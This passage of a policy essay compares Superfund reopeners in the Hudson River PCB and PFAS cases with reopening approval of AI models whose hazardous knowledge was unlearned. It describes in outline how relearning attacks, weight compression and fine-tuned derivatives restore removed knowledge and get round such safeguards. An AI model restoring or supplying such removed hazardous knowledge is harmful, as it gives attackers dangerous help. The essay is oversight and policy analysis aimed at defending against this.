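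These figures do not show how often EPA uses reopeners, and the agency does not seem to publish a count. The closest thing to a count is its 1995 statement that it had needed work beyond the chosen remedy in "few situations". That is some evidence against Addison's prediction, but it is old and came from an agency trying to persuade companies to settle.

Reviews are especially important where safety depends on institutional controls, such as the digging ban at Rocky Flats, because people can forget or ignore a legal restriction. EPA's *Overview of Substantive Changes from 2011–2014 Remedial Design/Remedial Action Consent Decree* describes a preference for controls attached to the property over controls in a contract. Unlike a contract, a restriction recorded against the land can bind later owners. The licence on an open-weight model is closer to a contract. It may forbid users to restore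 hazardous knowledge, but the developer can't easily enforce it against someone who downloaded the model anonymously or got a copy from someone else.

### The Hudson River

Two General Electric factories in New York State released up to 1.3 million pounds of PCBs into the upper Hudson River over about 30 years, until 1977. PCBs are industrial chemicals that build up in fish and probably cause cancer. EPA chose dredging as the remedy in 2002, and General Electric removed about 2.75 million cubic yards of contaminated sediment between 2009 and 2015.

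In April 2019 EPA certified the work as complete, which brought the company's covenant for future liability into effect. In a five-year review finished the same month, EPA deferred judgement on whether the remedy protected people because it did not yet have enough data on PCBs in fish. New York sued, arguing that EPA could not certify a clean-up without knowing whether it had worked.

A federal court ruled for EPA in 2021. According to Feltman-Frank, the judge found that the law did not require EPA to declare a site protective before certifying the work. The consent decree also excluded later monitoring from its definition of the clean-up, so the clean-up could be complete while monitoring continued. The judge said that a company with a covenant is still "not off the hook". He or she suggested that a later finding of "not protective" would have to rest on new data, which would probably trigger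 the new-information reopener. New York had missed its chance to object to the decree's wording before the court adopted it.

In July 2024 EPA published a draft of its next review, which again deferred judgement. The agency wanted several more years of fish data and expected to have enough by 2027, twelve years after the dredging ended. In the meantime, protection depends largely on anglers following the state's rules and advice against keeping or eating fish from the upper river.

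A regulator of AI models could easily end up in New York's position. If a certificate only confirms that a developer carried out an agreed unlearning procedure, the developer could earn it by running RMU correctly, even if relearning would restore the knowledge. The regulator should therefore define completion by test results and settle the wording before work starts.

### When the science changes

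PFAS, a large group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, show how new knowledge can cast doubt on an old decision even if the clean-up went well. Manufacturers used them in products such as firefighting foam, and for decades most clean-up plans did not mention them. Feltman-Frank reports that by June 2020 EPA had identified PFAS in the groundwater at 233 sites on the National Priorities List.

EPA's view of two of these chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, changed quickly. In 2016 it advised that drinking water contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of the two combined. In 2022 it lowered the advisory level to 0.004 parts per trillion for PFOA and 0.02 for PFOS. These advisories were not legally binding, but in 2024 EPA set an enforceable limit of 4 parts per trillion for each. The same year, it designated both as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, partly so that it could make polluters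 pay for the cleanup.

How this affects a settled case depends on what EPA knew. If nobody had found PFOA at the site before certification, Feltman-Frank thinks the unknown-conditions reopener clearly applies. If EPA knew the chemical was there but considered it harmless, the government would have to rely on the new-information reopener. Whether the designation itself counts as new information is unsettled, though Feltman-Frank expects EPA to argue that it does.

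A reopener is useful only if someone looks for the problem. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *U.S. EPA Designates Two Most Studied PFAS as 'Hazardous Substances'*, a law firm's summary of the rule, says EPA acknowledges that it could reopen closed sites and will probably use five-year reviews to examine them. But Foley & Lardner's *U.S. EPA Finalizes Designation of Two PFAS Chemicals as Hazardous Substances* quotes the agency as saying that the designation will not require anyone to test for the two chemicals at listed or deleted sites. A site could therefore keep its clean record because nobody has tested for them.

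PFAS may also help explain the recent deferrals. In the three years of reviews above, EPA deferred judgement on 43 of 102 remedies at federal facilities but only 49 of 678 elsewhere. Many federal sites are military bases, where crews used a lot of firefighting foam containing PFAS.

The same thing could happen with models. A developer can remove only the knowledge that experts currently consider dangerous. If a laboratory later discovers that a common technique makes a virus easier to build, a model that passed every test at release could still explain the technique. The developer would have done nothing wrong, but the release decision would need review. Under the NRC's rule, the decision would stand because the model had met the criteria that applied to it.

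### What should reopen a model's release

A regulator could write the triggers into the release decision, so that nobody has to negotiate them during an emergency. The four below would cover most of the failures described so far:

| Trigger | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| A stronger relearning method | An independent team restores the knowledge past the agreed limit, using no more resources than the release decision assumed an attacker would have |
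| A new compressed version | The compressed model exceeds the limit on written answers about removed topics |
| A capable derivative | Someone publishes a modified copy that gives the hazardous help |
| An incident | Investigators find that someone used the model, or a copy of it, in an attempt to cause serious harm |

The release of a compressed version of the model should be one of the events that reopen the decision, because rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning even when nobody intends it to. A derivative model that has regained the hazardous knowledge is more serious than a new attack method, because using it takes no skill.

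A better unlearning method should not be enough to reopen the decision, for the same reason that the EPA does not reopen a case over better clean-up technology. If the existing removal still holds, the developer can save the new method for its next model. But a change in how people can use the model should prompt new tests. A hosted model that was safe when users could only prompt it may no longer be safe once the company gives it a search engine or lets customers fine-tune it.

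A trigger can also be a number, so that everyone knows in advance what kind of result would reopen the decision. Addison mentions a settlement that the government could reopen if the clean-up cost more than $94 million. Similarly, the regulator might accept that knowledge was removed from a model on evidence that restoring it costs at least $100,000, and reopen the decision if someone shows how to do it for $20,000.

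#### How much evidence, and how soon

EPA's broad reopener suits a hosted model better than the NRC's narrow one, because a precaution is less burdensome and easy to reverse. If a credible team reports a new attack, the company can switch off fine-tuning for two weeks while testers check the report. A false alarm would inconvenience some customers, but would do far less harm than digging up a riverbed needlessly. Before ordering the company to withdraw the model permanently, the regulator could apply a test closer to the NRC's and require confirmed results and a significant threat.

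Five years between reviews would be far too long. Li and colleagues published RMU in 2024, and Deeb and Roger published their successful attack the same year, but a five-year schedule would have put the first review in 2029. A hosted model probably needs relearning tests every few months, using the best attacks then available, and an immediate review when one of the triggers occurs. The intervals could grow longer if several rounds of new attacks failed.

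The regulator could also copy the consent decree's rule about what EPA already knows. Before the release decision, the developer would file the results of every attack it had tried, including the successful ones. If the regulator accepted the model anyway, those results could not reopen the case by themselves, but an attack the developer had left out could. A developer that ran many tests would therefore be more certain that the decision would stand than one that ran a single test.

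### What the regulator can still do

A company that hosts its model has several remedies short of withdrawing it. It can restore stricter refusals, filter answers, stop outside fine-tuning, or limit access to vetted users. It can also go back to an earlier model, or repeat the unlearning and submit the result for new tests. These measures take effect for every customer at once, but they don't affect stolen copies of the weights.

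For an open-weight model, the regulator can ask download sites to remove the files and ask the developer to publish a warning and a safer version. Companies that built products on the model may switch to the safer version, because they have reputations and customers to protect. But someone who wants the hazardous knowledge will keep the old file. The regulator can also delay the developer's next release or pay for other defences, such as better screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

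Warnings also carry a risk, because attackers could learn from a detailed announcement of a model's failure which file to look for. The company running a hosted model can fix the problem before anyone publishes the method. If the model is open-weight, researchers could report the method privately to the regulator, but delaying publication would only postpone the risk, because others may find the same attack.

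### Should open weights need stricter proof?

If a regulator can't correct a mistake after release, it has a strong reason to make fewer of them. A simple calculation with invented figures gives an idea of how many fewer. Let *p* be the probability that the removal claim is false, *h* the expected harm per year from a model that still has the knowledge, and *T* the number of years before the danger ends. The expected harm from accepting the claim is

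$$E = p \times h \times T$$

Suppose a company can detect and correct a hosted model's failure within three months, so *T* is 0.25. The open-weight version stays dangerous until equally good help is freely available elsewhere, which might take five years. With the same *h*, the open-weight release is 20 times as harmful. A regulator that tolerates a 5 per cent chance of error for the hosted model could tolerate only 0.25 per cent for the open one. The difference may be larger, because the company can also watch for misuse of the hosted model, which would lower its *h*.

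Part of this extra proof would be easy to get with a longer test. In the earlier example of a four-choice test with a 30 per cent limit, lowering the false-release rate from 5 to 0.25 per cent raises the number of questions from about 860 to about 1,600. But a longer test can't reduce the larger uncertainty about whether someone will invent a better attack.

A staged release would help more. The developer would first host the model and give outside teams the full weights under contract so that they could try to restore the knowledge. If the removal survived a year of serious attempts, including methods invented during that year, the developer could ask permission to publish the weights. Meanwhile, the regulator could still act on what it learned. The teams' copies could be stolen, but a year of failed attacks would be much better evidence than a single round of tests before publication.

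Developers of open models could object that this would slow useful research, including research on unlearning itself. Deeb and Roger could run their experiments because anyone can download Llama 3 8B. The objection is convincing for models that add little danger to what is already public, and *T* is close to zero for them anyway. For a model well ahead of the public ones, the contracts with outside teams would keep some of the research benefit, and the regulator could still reverse its decision.

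The conditions on a release should also depend on how permanent the removal is. Superfund offers a fuller covenant not to sue for a more permanent remedy, and a developer who filtered the training data could reasonably ask for fewer conditions than one who unlearned the material afterwards. An attacker who fine-tunes a filtered model on hazardous papers is, in a sense, adding new contamination, so the developer is less to blame. But the resulting model is just as dangerous to everyone else. The developer's reduced blame is therefore a good reason to limit its liability, and a much weaker reason to approve the release.

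### Bonds, premiums and liability

Superfund also requires companies to back their promises with money. Under the 2014 model decree, companies have to monitor whether their financial guarantee is still large enough, and EPA can demand reports on their finances at any time. If a company stops work, EPA can take over and charge it for the cost. This arrangement works because money can pay another contractor to dig up the soil. It would not work for a released model file, which no contractor can retrieve from thousands of private computers.

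A bond could still make a developer more careful before release, though the amount required may be unrealistic. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that causes $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million. If the developer posts a $10 million bond that it loses only after an attack, its expected loss is $1,000. To make the developer face the full expected harm, the bond would have to be $100 billion, which hardly any company could provide.

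Liability after an attack has the same problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. Superfund makes companies liable even if they were not at fault, and it can hold any one of them responsible for the whole clean-up. A similar rule would help victims who could not prove which of several models had helped an attacker most, but not if the developer had gone bankrupt. EPA has given up reopeners in some cases where the company had filed for bankruptcy.

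A premium avoids part of this difficulty because the developer pays it before release and doesn't get it back. In the example, a $10 million premium would equal the expected harm. EPA already considers such payments when a company wants a settlement with fewer reopeners. The regulator would still have to estimate the chance of an attack from almost no past cases.

A bond is easier to tie to a failed removal than to a catastrophe. The developer could deposit $50 million and lose it if an independent team restored the knowledge within two years for less than an agreed cost. A developer who privately put the chance of this at 10 per cent would expect to lose $5 million, while one who put it at 60 per cent would expect to lose $30 million and might decide not to publish. Part of the money could go to the team that found the failure, if it reported the method privately, and the rest could pay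 for DNA screening and other defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.
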